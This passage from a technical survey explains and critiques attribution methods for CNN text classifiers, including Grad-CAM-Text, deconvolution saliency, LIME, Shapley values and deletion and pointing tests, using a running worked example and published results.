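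SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, gives "good" some credit. If the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 0.5, "good songs" beats "great cast" in about a quarter of the copies. But the amount of credit depends on the noise level, and the noisy vectors don't correspond to any words.

### Grad-CAM-Text

The methods described so far trace the score all the way back to the word vectors. Grad-CAM, a method for images, stops at the last convolutional layer and shows which regions of a picture activated it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted it to text in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019). Their classifier had a hidden layer in its head, so they could not use Jacovi and colleagues' method.

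Grad-CAM-Text first calculates the effect of each filter j on the target class:

E_j = max(∂s_k/∂p_j, 0) × p_j

A word's value is the sum of E_j over the filters whose winning n-gram contains the word. In the example, filter A has a slope of 1.2 and a pooled value of 2.5, so its effect is 3.0. "Great" and "cast" each receive the full 3.0, although the trace gives "cast" only 0.6. Filter B has a negative slope, so its effect is zero and the explanation leaves out "dull plot". The word values add up to 6.0, twelve times the class score.

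Crediting the whole phrase is less of a problem here because the method displays n-grams rather than single words. It picks the non-overlapping winning n-grams whose words have the highest total scores. But these totals favour long phrases. A two-word filter with an effect of 3.0 adds 6.0 to its phrase's total, while a four-word filter with an effect of 2.0 adds 8.0. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used filters of two, three and four words, so this could change which phrases appear. Dividing each effect by the n-gram's length, or using slot contributions, would remove the advantage.

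Grad-CAM-Text also discards negative effects at a different step from the image version. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the image version adds up the effects at each place before setting negative totals to zero, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Grad-CAM-Text discards negative effects for each filter before adding. If a word has a strong positive effect on the class through one filter and an equally strong negative effect through another, it therefore still looks like good evidence for the class.

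### Text Deconvolution Saliency

Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018) adapted another image technique, deconvolution, in *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)* to help linguists find patterns that distinguish authors. Their network has 512 three-word filters and a hidden layer of 100 units. To explain a text, they keep the trained convolution and replace the layers after it with a transposed convolution, which runs in the opposite direction. It multiplies each filter's weights by each of that filter's scores and maps the result back to the words that produced the score. This gives one vector per word, and the word's saliency is the sum of the numbers in that vector.

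Applying the idea to filters A and B, with negative scores set to zero, gives 2.5 for "great", 1.25 for "cast", 2.0 for "good", 1.0 for "songs", −2.5 for "dull" and 1.25 for "plot". "Good" now receives credit because the calculation starts from the scores before pooling. However, "plot" gets the same value as "cast", although "plot" counts against the positive class and "cast" counts for it. The calculation doesn't use the head, so the values would be the same for every class.

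There is a more basic objection to summing over the vector. Reversing the sign of the first number in every word vector, and of the matching filter weights, leaves all filter scores and predictions unchanged but changes the saliency of "great" from 2.5 to −2.5. Gradient times input avoids this because it multiplies the word vector by the weights, so the two reversals cancel.

Vanni and colleagues tested the method on English film reviews, speeches by French presidents since 1958, and works by 22 Latin authors. They compared the network with a z-test, which scores how much more often a word occurs in the texts of one author or class than expected by chance.

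| Texts | Accuracy of z-test | Accuracy of network |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 97% |
| French | 89% | 91% |
| Latin | 84% | 93% |

One English review mentioned that the writer's neighbour "fell asleep". The sum of its words' z-scores indicated a positive review, partly because "and" scored 12.23, but the network classified it as negative. "Asleep" is only slightly typical of negative reviews, but "fall" and "asleep" together are highly typical. The z-test attributed a speech by Emmanuel Macron to Charles de Gaulle, while the network correctly attributed it to Macron. Saliency was highest around "transformations profondes" (deep changes), a phrase that never occurs in Macron's training speeches, although the two words often appear near each other there. The z-test also attributed a passage by the Roman historian Livy to Caesar. The correlation between saliency and z-scores in that passage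 was 0.38, which Vanni and colleagues say was among the highest in their data, so saliency does not simply reproduce word frequencies.

These examples are weaker evidence for the linguistic patterns that the researchers read into them. They chose to present only cases in which the z-test failed, although they say they found none in which it succeeded and the saliency failed. They also suggest that the network recognised Macron partly by a subjunctive verb early in the passage combined with a future verb near the end. A three-word filter can't cover both verbs, so if the network did combine them, it did so in the later layers, which the saliency calculation leaves out.

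A follow-up by Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020), *From text saliency to linguistic objects*, confirmed that the original measure could not show whether a word counted for or against a class. They trained a network to recognise US presidents and examined a speech by Donald Trump. "Poverty" had high saliency, although Trump uses the word less than other presidents do and it is far more typical of Lyndon Johnson.

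Their weighted version places the deconvolution inside the network, before the hidden layer, and passes each word's vector through the remaining layers on its own:

weighted saliency of word t = V ReLU(H_t x_t + c) + d

Here x_t is the word's deconvolved vector, H_t holds the hidden layer's weights for that position, V holds the output weights, and c and d are constants. The formula gives each word one signed value per class, and "poverty" now has a small negative value for Trump. The values do not add up to the class score, because the formula adds the constants once for every word, while the network adds them once for the whole text. The formula also applies the ReLU to each word separately, so two words that together switch on a hidden unit may each appear to have no effect on it.

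## Removing words to explain a prediction and to test an explanation

Comparing a classifier's scores before and after removing a word requires no knowledge of filters or gradients. Researchers use this procedure both to produce attributions and to test attributions from other methods.

### Leaving out one word

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, gives each word the amount by which the class score falls when that word is missing:

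R_t = s_k(text) − s_k(text without word t)

Removing each word in turn from a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, including one on the full text. A one-layer CNN needs less computation, because removing a word changes only the n-grams that contain it, and a program can reuse the other filter scores.

Leave-one-out can detect words that stop a phrase from winning, which the exact trace misses. For example, the filter that scores "is not useful" at 2.86 includes −3.4 for "not" in that score. Suppose again that a different phrase wins with a score of 3 and the head weight is 1. The trace gives "not" a value of 0. Setting the vector for "not" to zero raises the score of "is not useful" to 6.26, so that phrase wins and the class score rises by 3.26. Leave-one-out therefore gives "not" a value of −3.26.

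The result depends on how the program removes a word. It can set the word's vector to zero, replace the word with a special marker, or delete the word and close the gap. In the review "great cast good songs dull plot", whose positive score is 0.5 with the linear head, zeroing "plot" raises the score by 0.5. Deleting "plot" raises it by 2.5, because "dull" becomes the last word and no two-word n-gram starts with it any more. With padding at the end of the text, one still would.

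In a max-pooling network, the main weakness of leave-one-out is the runner-up effect, which hides the value of "good" in this review.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes different combinations of words. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, illustrate it with the sentence "I hate this movie". LIME runs the classifier on variants such as "hate this movie" and "I this movie", then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, usually giving more weight to variants closer to the original text. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

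Suppose that only "great" and "good" can be removed from the example review. There are four variants.

| Words kept | Positive score |
|---|---|
| great and good | 0.5 |
| great only | 0.5 |
| good only | −0.1 |
| neither | −1.9 |

If all four variants count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives "great" 1.5 and "good" 0.9. If the variant without either word counts half as much as the others, the values are 1.32 and 0.72. If it doesn't count at all, they are 0.6 and 0, the same as leave-one-out. LIME's values depend on these weights, which the classifier doesn't determine.

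Shapley values settle the weights with a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Imagine that the words join the text one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it joins:

φ_t = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and t) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of words that do not include t, and v(S) is the class score when only the words in S are present. Two removable words can be added in two orders. Adding "great" first raises the score from −1.9 to 0.5, and adding it second raises the score from −0.1 to 0.5. These increases of 2.4 and 0.6 average 1.5, which is the value for "great". "Good" adds 1.8 if it is first and nothing if it is second, so its value is 0.9. The two values add up to 2.4, the drop in score when both words are removed.

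The next table allows all six words to be removed, which requires the scores of 64 variants.

| Word | Exact trace | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.463 |
| cast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.322 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0.863 |
| songs | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |
| dull | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.945 |
| plot | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.325 |
| Total | 0.5 | −1.3 | 0.5 |

The trace shows how the network arrived at its score for this text. Leave-one-out shows how the score would change if only one word were removed, which a reviewer would want to know before changing a single word. Shapley values show how much each word adds to the score on average over all combinations of words. Of the three methods, only Shapley values reveal "good" as usable evidence, but because they are averages, they do not predict the effect of any particular edit.

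According to Sarpong and Commey, the most consequential choice in a Shapley method is often how to define an absent feature. One common approach replaces the feature with a fixed reference, such as a zero vector. Another averages the prediction over realistic inputs that share the remaining features, which for text would mean replacing the missing words with others that suit the context. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

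Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of word combinations doubles with every extra word and passes a million at 20 words. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, samples some of the combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights that make the coefficients approach the Shapley values. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) restricts the combinations to words near one another. In one of its experiments, on a CNN that classified film reviews with 90.1% accuracy, the available computation limited C-Shapley to runs of up to four words. This restriction is a drawback in a max-pooling classifier, because two phrases that compete in the same filter may be hundreds of words apart, and a method that never varies them together can't show that one can replace the other.

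### Shapley values for filters

A CNN allows another way to reduce the computation, because its head receives only a fixed number of pooled values. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, calculate a Shapley value for each pooled value and assign it to the n-gram that produced that pooled value. They trained a network with 150 filters, each one to three words wide, on Amazon reviews of electronic products.

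Several filters often select the same phrase, so the method adds up the values of identical n-grams and then merges n-grams that overlap. In a review containing "i am extremely pleased with this tv", four filters selected "extremely pleased" and others selected longer phrases containing it. After merging, the explanation showed "am extremely pleased with" once, with a value of 3.749. Merging can also join words that don't belong together. In the same review, it produced "good the picture ease of", which runs from the end of one statement into the next.

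The head of this network is linear, so the Shapley values need no sampling. When a score is a sum of one term per filter, the Shapley value of filter j is

φ_j = W_kj (p_j − average of p_j over the reference texts)

This formula applies to the class score, not the probability. Zhao and colleagues evidently explained the score, because one filter's value, 1.192 for "no problems", is larger than any possible change in a probability. Their method therefore gives the same result as tracing the score to n-grams and subtracting each filter's average. The subtraction usefully separates out the background amount that a filter adds to almost every text. If the head had a hidden layer, the terms would interact, and the Shapley calculation would do more than subtract averages.

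This method cannot detect the runner-up effect. It replaces values after pooling, so switching off "great cast" doesn't let "good songs" take its place, and "good songs" receives no credit.

### Sufficient and necessary phrases

A list of 100 phrases with their values is hard to read, even if every value is correct. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze shorten it by finding the phrases that determine the predicted class. They begin with the positive n-grams, the phrases that support the predicted class, and switch an n-gram off by setting the pooled value of every filter that selected it to zero.

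- A set of positive n-grams is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the other positive n-grams are off.
- A positive n-gram is necessary if switching it off changes the prediction.

To find a small sufficient set of n-grams, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze switch off those that support the predicted class, starting with the weakest, until the prediction changes. They leave on the n-grams that count against the class. Carter and colleagues had earlier looked for words that suffice when everything else is missing, but Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object that a few words of praise will easily produce a positive prediction once all the criticism is gone.

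For the question "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", the network correctly predicted that the answer is a number, and "far is" and "how far is" were each sufficient for that prediction. In "soggy and not good", the phrase "not good" was both sufficient and necessary. Other predictions have no necessary phrase because several phrases could each have been sufficient.

The network misclassified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and the method identified "not" as both sufficient and necessary for that prediction. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze deleted "not" from the sentence, the prediction changed to positive, which confirmed the explanation. They attribute the error to the small training set of 2,250 sentences and suggest adding examples that use "not" in similar ways.

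Switching off filters can overstate how necessary a phrase is. In the running example, switching off "great cast" lowers the positive score to −2.5, but zeroing the two words lowers it only to −0.1, because filter A then takes its score from "good songs". Suppose the network predicts "positive" whenever the positive score is above zero, and filter A gave "good songs" 2.2 instead of 2.0. Zeroing "great cast" would then leave a positive score of 1.2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 0.14, so the prediction would not change, but the phrase would still count as necessary under the method that switches off filters.

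Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze rank the n-grams with an adapted form of LRP. In their example, a unit's inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. Dividing each contribution by this sum gives shares of 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the input that lowered the unit's value most appears to have raised it most. They instead divide by the sum of the absolute contributions, 7, which gives −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14.

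This corrects the signs, but the shares now add up to −0.14 instead of 1, so the method no longer conserves the score. The change may also be unnecessary, because the signs come out wrong only if the program multiplies the shares by a positive number, such as a probability. If it starts from the score of −1, ordinary LRP gives −3, 2, 1 and −1, which are the original contributions.

For classifiers that end in a softmax, they also subtract an n-gram's average contribution to the other classes. In "great pocket pc phone combination", "great" added slightly more to the positive class than "great pocket pc" (0.082 against 0.079), but "great pocket pc" ranked first because it lowered the negative class more.

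They compared their values with LIME's on two sentences and found that both methods highlighted the same main words. LIME also gave a small value to "can", which no filter had selected, and they concluded that the word had no impact. This conclusion doesn't follow if LIME deletes words and closes the gap, as in their illustration. Deleting "can" from "any grandmother can make a roasted chicken" creates the new n-gram "grandmother make", which might change a pooled value.

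### Deletion curves

If an attribution is faithful, removing the words it ranks highest should damage the prediction more than removing other words. Arras and colleagues introduced this test for text in their first paper on LRP and extended it in their second. They took the 4,963 test posts from 20 Newsgroups that had at least 100 words, zeroed up to 50 words in each, one at a time, and recorded the accuracy after each removal. They compared LRP with squared gradients and with random order, averaged over ten runs.

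| Posts at the start | Class explained | Words removed first | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | True class | Most relevant | Fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with squared gradients, slowest in random order |
| Misclassified | True class | Least relevant | Rose most with LRP; rose less with squared gradients than in random order |
| Misclassified | Predicted class | Most relevant | Rose most with LRP |

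The first experiment shows that both methods find words the network depends on, and that LRP finds them better. The result of the second is mostly due to squared gradients having no sign. LRP's lowest values belong to words that count against the true class, so removing them helps the network, whereas the lowest squared gradients are mostly zeros and belong to words that had no effect. In the third experiment, removing the words that supported the wrong class let the network recover the right one, which is evidence that LRP can help find the cause of an error.

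Arras and colleagues ran all three experiments on networks with filters one, two and three words wide. The networks started with nearly the same accuracy, between 79.75% and 80.19% on the full test set, but in the first experiment the two with wider filters lost accuracy faster. Arras and colleagues see this as weak evidence that those filters respond to pairs or triples of words, so that a missing word also makes its neighbours less informative.

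These curves plot accuracy, which changes only when a post's predicted class changes. A removal that cut the probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.6 would leave the curve flat. Plotting the class score would show such changes and make it possible to check the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A deletion curve needs a full ranking of the words, but many explanations consist only of a few highlighted ones. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for such explanations with the ERASER benchmark in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as follows, where s is the probability of the predicted class and R is the set of highlighted words:

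comprehensiveness = s(text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(text) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is also good because it means those words alone can support the prediction.

The two can conflict. In the running example, the trace ranks "great" and "cast" highest, while the Shapley values rank "great" and "good" highest. The table uses the class score instead of the probability, but the same pair does better with either.

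| Highlighted words | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, cast | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −2.5 |
| great, good | −1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1.9 |

The pair "great" and "good" scores better on comprehensiveness, while "great" and "cast" scores better on sufficiency. Max-pooling makes this kind of conflict likely. To score well on comprehensiveness, an explanation must include the strongest words of every competing phrase, whereas one complete phrase is enough for sufficiency. Both sufficiency scores are negative because keeping only the praise also removes "dull plot". Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze avoid this problem by leaving the negative phrases in place.

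### Nine methods on the same CNN

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine explainability methods on three kinds of network, including a CNN with ReLU, max-pooling and a linear head. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (e-SNLI) and classifying long film reviews and tweets by sentiment. To test faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured the area under the curve of lost performance.

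Gradient methods did best on this test. The CNN had the highest faithfulness scores of the three networks for seven of the nine methods, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to its simple structure. The CNN may also be more sensitive to masked words. The score measures how much performance a network loses, so a more sensitive network will score highly even if the explanations are no better.

The table shows their overall CNN results for some of the methods. Each number averages five properties: faithfulness, agreement with words that people marked, how well an explanation indicates the network's confidence, and two kinds of consistency.

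| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.209 | 0.468 | 0.384 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.554 | 0.411 | 0.594 |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.630 |
| Gradient, size | 0.875 | 0.796 | 0.631 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.576 | 0.662 | 0.613 |
| Gradient times input, size | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.636 |

"Size" means the length of a word's vector of values, which is never negative, while "average" keeps the signs. Leave-one-out did worse than random values on the film reviews. The runner-up effect may be part of the reason, because a long review usually contains another phrase that can replace the one that lost a word, and these reviews had 835 words on average, against about 20 for the tweets. But the scores cannot settle this, because they average faithfulness with properties such as human agreement, which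 measures plausibility.

The results for gradient times input are harder to explain. In a CNN like this one, averaging over the dimensions should rank words in the same order as the exact trace if the gradient starts from the class score. Yet the unsigned version did better. Arras and colleagues, by contrast, found that keeping the sign helped. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many values smooths out the differences. Such smoothing could affect the other properties but not a deletion test, because dividing every word's total by the same number doesn't change their order.

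### Texts with holes in them

The most common objection to deletion tests is that the classifier was not trained on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues raised it for text in 2021. If accuracy falls after 50 words are removed, the reason may be that the evidence is gone or that the input is unlike the training texts. But Atanasova and colleagues cite research in which models remained confident after most of their input was removed, even though the few words left looked like nonsense to people.

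In a one-layer CNN, removing words causes problems mainly in the head. A zero vector adds exactly zero to an n-gram's score, so replacing a single word with one causes nothing unusual inside a filter. Removing half of a text, however, lowers most pooled values at once, possibly below any that occurred in training. A text of only zero vectors always gets the same default class, so deletion curves for texts of that class end at high accuracy, however good the attribution was.

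In the ROAR test (remove and retrain), researchers use an explanation method to rank the words in every training and test document, remove the highest-ranked words, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The new network is trained on texts with gaps, so any loss of accuracy must come from the missing information, not from the network's unfamiliarity with gaps. However, the test measures what a network can learn from the remaining words, not what the original network used. Suppose many positive reviews contain both "great" and "good". Once "great" is removed, a new network can learn to rely on "good" and lose no accuracy, so "great" will look unimportant even if the original network depended on it.

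A recursive version for text reduces this problem by calculating new attributions with each retrained network before removing more words. The next round would then remove "good". But the later attributions come from different networks, so the test evaluates a method in general rather than its explanation of one classifier. Both versions also require many training runs. Ten levels of removal with five random starting points would take 50 runs for each method. Another problem is that a network can learn the class from the positions of the gaps if a method marks early words in one class and late words in another.

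Training the classifier on masked text from the start avoids the repeated retraining. Madsen and colleagues do this with their language model, masking each word with a probability that varies from 0 to 1 so that training covers every degree of masking. Doing the same for a small CNN would take little compute, since it only requires replacing random words with a mask vector during training. The training would have to cover the whole range of masking used in the test, because a network trained with only a tenth of its words masked is still unprepared for half. However, this produces a new classifier, and testing it reveals little about one that is already in use. The new classifier may also learn to rely on any one of several cues, which would make each word look less important on its own.

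### Competing phrases and the order of removal

Training on masked text does not remove the runner-up effect, because max-pooling causes it. The table shows the example review's positive score as words are removed, starting with the highest-ranked word.

| Words removed | Order from the trace | Score | Order from Shapley values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| 1 | great | −0.1 | great | −0.1 |
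| 2 | cast | −0.1 | good | −1.9 |
| 3 | good | −1.9 | cast | −1.9 |
| 4 | songs | −2.5 | songs | −2.5 |

Once "great" has been removed, removing "cast" has no effect, because the network is already using "good songs" instead. The Shapley order therefore does better on a deletion test, even though the trace is an exact account of the score the network computed.

Recalculating the trace after each removal would close the gap. After "great" is removed, the trace gives "good" 1.8 and "songs" 0.6, so "good" is removed next. Arras and colleagues calculated relevance only once, on the complete posts, so their curves probably understate how well LRP identifies the words behind each successive score. But a test with recalculation evaluates one explanation of the complete text and another after each removal, and a reader sees only the first.

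### Explanations fitted to the test

Deletion tests also favour methods that use deletion themselves. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains transformer classifiers by comparing a text's internal values with those of reference texts, which gives up to 30 candidate attributions per class. It then runs a deletion test on each candidate and averages those that score more than one standard deviation above the mean. Han, Lee and Lee evaluated the final attribution by removing words and measuring the fall in probability, and report an average improvement by a factor of 1.30 over the next best method. The other methods had no such selection step, so some of the improvement may come from selecting candidates with nearly the same measure used in the evaluation.

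A milder form of this overlap affects Arras and colleagues' comparison. In their network, LRP is close to gradient times input, so it estimates the effect of zeroing a word, while squared gradients do not. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know which words would weaken the prediction if removed, but it does not show that squared gradients fail to measure what they are meant to measure.

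In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to produce attributions that do well on ten faithfulness measures. They observe that the measures often conflict, but prove that a single attribution can be the best on all ten. They assume that an attribution exists whose word values, summed over any set of words, match the effects of removing those sets as closely as possible, whichever sets are compared.

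No such attribution exists for the running example. Removing "cast" lowers the score by 0.6 and removing "good" doesn't change it, so "cast" must have the higher value. But removing "great" and "good" together lowers the score by 2.4, compared with 0.6 for "great" and "cast", so "good" must have the higher value. A single runner-up is enough to violate the assumption, so the theorem is hard to apply to max-pooling networks.

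Guo and colleagues report the best overall results across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. They trained their network on explanations selected with the same ten measures used to evaluate it, so these results show that an explainer can learn to satisfy the measures. The results don't establish whether it also describes the classifier better. Tests in which researchers know the true cause, such as documents spliced together from different topics, are better suited to checking that.

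### Which removals should an attribution predict?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology and found that such measures do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue against looking for the most accurate measure, because the measures test different claims. They sort eight of them into three groups. The first checks whether the attribution's numbers match the changes in the score, the second whether removing the important words lowers the score, and the third whether the important words alone can sustain it. A highlighted phrase doesn't show which of these claims is being made, so the choice of measure has to depend on the explanation's purpose.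 Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. They find that the law and the purpose of the notice justify some choices in one bank's procedure for selecting reasons, but leave others open.

Infidelity belongs to the first group. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the actual change, so lower is better. Even on this one measure, the attribution that scores best depends on which words the tester removes. The table uses the version of the example in which the tester can remove only "great" and "good".

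| Words removed | Exact trace | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 1.62 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Both together | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| All three removals equally often | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.54 |

Under Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, a removal is valid only if the model was trained to handle it. A classifier trained without any masking would therefore have no valid removals, whereas all three rows of the table would be valid for one trained with every degree of masking.

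Their own input attribution is a form of leave-one-out with a trained mask, so it is exact for single words by construction, but its accuracy on combinations is not guaranteed. In the example, leave-one-out predicts that removing both words will lower the score by 0.6, an error of 1.8. The trace is also wrong by up to 1.8, when only "great" is removed, and the Shapley values are wrong by up to 0.9. The best pair of numbers, 1.2 for "great" and 0.6 for "good", is still wrong by 0.6 on every removal. If the tolerance is smaller than 0.6, no attribution with one number per word can be faithful to this classifier, and an explanation would have to report the effect of "great" and "good" as a pair.

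## Tests in which the true cause is known

Deletion tests are hard to interpret, partly because a classifier may never have been trained on texts with missing words. Some researchers avoid this problem by building texts, or a whole training set, in which they know which words should decide the prediction. They then check whether an attribution ranks those words highest.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time. A trained classifier then assigned each of these hybrid documents to a class. If it chose "medicine", the reason should lie in a sentence from a medical post. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest for the predicted class comes from a document of that class:

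hit = 1 if y(t*) = predicted class, otherwise 0, where t* = argmax_t R_t

Here y(t*) is the true class of the document that word t* came from. A method's pointing accuracy is its share of hits.

Suppose "great cast good songs dull plot" is a small hybrid document, with the first four words taken from a positive review and the last two from a negative one. The network predicts "positive" whenever the positive score is above zero. The score here is 0.5, so a method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is one of the first four. The exact trace, Shapley values and leave-one-out all rank "great" first or tied for first, so all three score a hit and the test can't distinguish between them. A word chosen at random would score a hit two times out of three.

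The test does detect methods that ignore signs. Suppose we replace "dull" with a milder word, "slow", whose vector is (−1, 0), and change filter B's head weight to −1.3. The positive score is then 3.0 − 1.95 = 1.05. The squared gradient is 1.69 for "slow" and 1.44 for "great", so the squared-gradient method selects the criticism and fails the test.

### Results for the CNN

Poerner and colleagues used Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and 20 Newsgroups posts on twenty topics. They discarded hybrid documents whose predicted class matched none of the sentences, which left about 7,550 documents for Yelp and 3,022 to 3,230 for 20 Newsgroups, depending on the network. Their CNN had five-word filters, max-pooling and a linear head. They compared it with two recurrent networks, which read word by word, and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolution with recurrent pooling.

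They also introduced LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that samples 3,000 runs of one to six consecutive words, classifies each run on its own and fits a linear model to the results. The table shows the CNN's pointing accuracy beside the range for the four other networks. "Size" again means the unsigned length of a word's gradient vector.

| Method | Yelp, CNN | Yelp, others | Newsgroups, CNN | Newsgroups, others |
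|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, class score | 0.91 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| LIMSSE, probability | 0.94 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.86 |
| LIMSSE, predicted class only | 0.78 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78–0.81 |
| LRP | 0.86 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.79–0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Gradient times input, class score | 0.86 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Gradient times input, probability | 0.95 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.81 | 0.59–0.78 |
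| Integrated gradients, class score | 0.87 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.96 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Gradient size, class score | 0.68 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Gradient size, probability | 0.74 | 0.57–0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Integrated gradient size, class score | 0.70 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.82 | 0.21–0.58 |
| Integrated gradient size, probability | 0.77 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23–0.56 |
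| One word zeroed | 0.61 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.82 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Three words zeroed | 0.59 | 0.61–0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Seven words zeroed | 0.70 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.84 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.21 | 0.19–0.22 |

On the newsgroup documents, LIMSSE, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input are practically tied for the CNN. LRP and gradient times input also have the same accuracy on both datasets, as expected, because they are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks. The choice of method matters more for the recurrent networks, where LIMSSE, LRP and DeepLIFT perform best. Poerner and colleagues recommend those three in general, with gradient times input as a good alternative for CNNs.

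On Yelp, the CNN's best results came from explaining the probability instead of the class score. With two classes, the gradient of the positive probability P is

∂P/∂w_t = P(1 − P) × ∂(s_pos − s_neg)/∂w_t

The factor P(1 − P) is the same for every word, so this version of gradient times input ranks words by their effect on the difference between the two scores. A word of praise may work mainly by lowering the negative score, which an explanation of the positive score alone would miss. The exact trace can also explain the difference by using the difference between the two rows of head weights. With biases kept separate, it would rank the words in the same order as the method that scored 0.95.

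Zeroing one word did worse than choosing at random on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues note that such methods can fail when a text contains more relevant words than they remove at once. In a CNN, the runner-up effect makes this failure likely when a text combines ten sentences from reviews. Phrases from the minority class have fewer competitors, so removing one may change the score more, which could explain why the result was below chance. Explaining only one of the two scores probably also contributed.

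In a separate experiment, Poerner and colleagues used recurrent networks to predict whether a sentence's verb was singular or plural, and tested whether the attributions identified the verb's subject. LRP and DeepLIFT did well again, but LIMSSE failed because its short samples often separate the subject from the verb.

### Did the network rely on the right sentence?

The pointing test assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the sentences from that class. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, since a positive review may include a complaint and almost certainly includes neutral sentences. Suppose "the parking was awful" comes from a positive review and leads the network to classify a hybrid document as negative. A faithful attribution would rank "awful" first, but the test would count this as a miss because the word comes from a positive review.

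Discarding documents with an unexpected class removed some of these cases from 20 Newsgroups, where it excluded 14% to 20% of the documents. On Yelp it excluded fewer than 0.1%, because ten sentences nearly always include both classes. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the absolute accuracies are unreliable but comparisons between methods are still valid. That conclusion is reasonable for a gap as large as the one between 0.68 and 0.95, but not for gaps of a few hundredths, because the misplaced evidence may not affect every method equally.

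A method can also get a hit by picking a word the network didn't use. In the example, an attribution that ranked "good" first would count as a hit, although max-pooling discarded "good songs". LIMSSE is especially likely to credit such words because it classifies short runs of words separately, so "good songs" often appears without "great cast" to compete with it. LIMSSE's high scores therefore show that it finds evidence the network could use, which may not be the evidence behind the prediction.

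*B-cos LM* (2025) uses a newer version of the test that makes the assumption safer. It joins segments of equal length in random order, taken only from texts that the model classified correctly and with the most confidence. It reports that explanations from language models modified to be easier to explain were consistently more faithful than those from methods applied to ordinary models. The classifiers were transformers such as BERT, so the result does not rank methods for CNNs.

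### Words that people marked

Poerner and colleagues also used 188 newsgroup posts on medicine and electronics in which a person had listed the relevant words. After excluding posts that a network misclassified, they had 137 to 150 left. A method scored a hit if its top word was on the person's list.

For the CNN, LIMSSE scored 0.82, DeepLIFT 0.80, LRP and gradient times input 0.79 each, gradient size 0.74, and zeroing one word 0.65. The gap between 0.82 and 0.79 is a difference of about four posts. For the other four networks, LRP scored between 0.72 and 0.85, but gradient times input scored as low as 0.14.

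This benchmark measures plausibility, so a faithful method can lose points on it. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in 20 Newsgroups, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could easily learn to associate it with that topic. LRP highlighted the name in one post, but the human annotator had not listed it.

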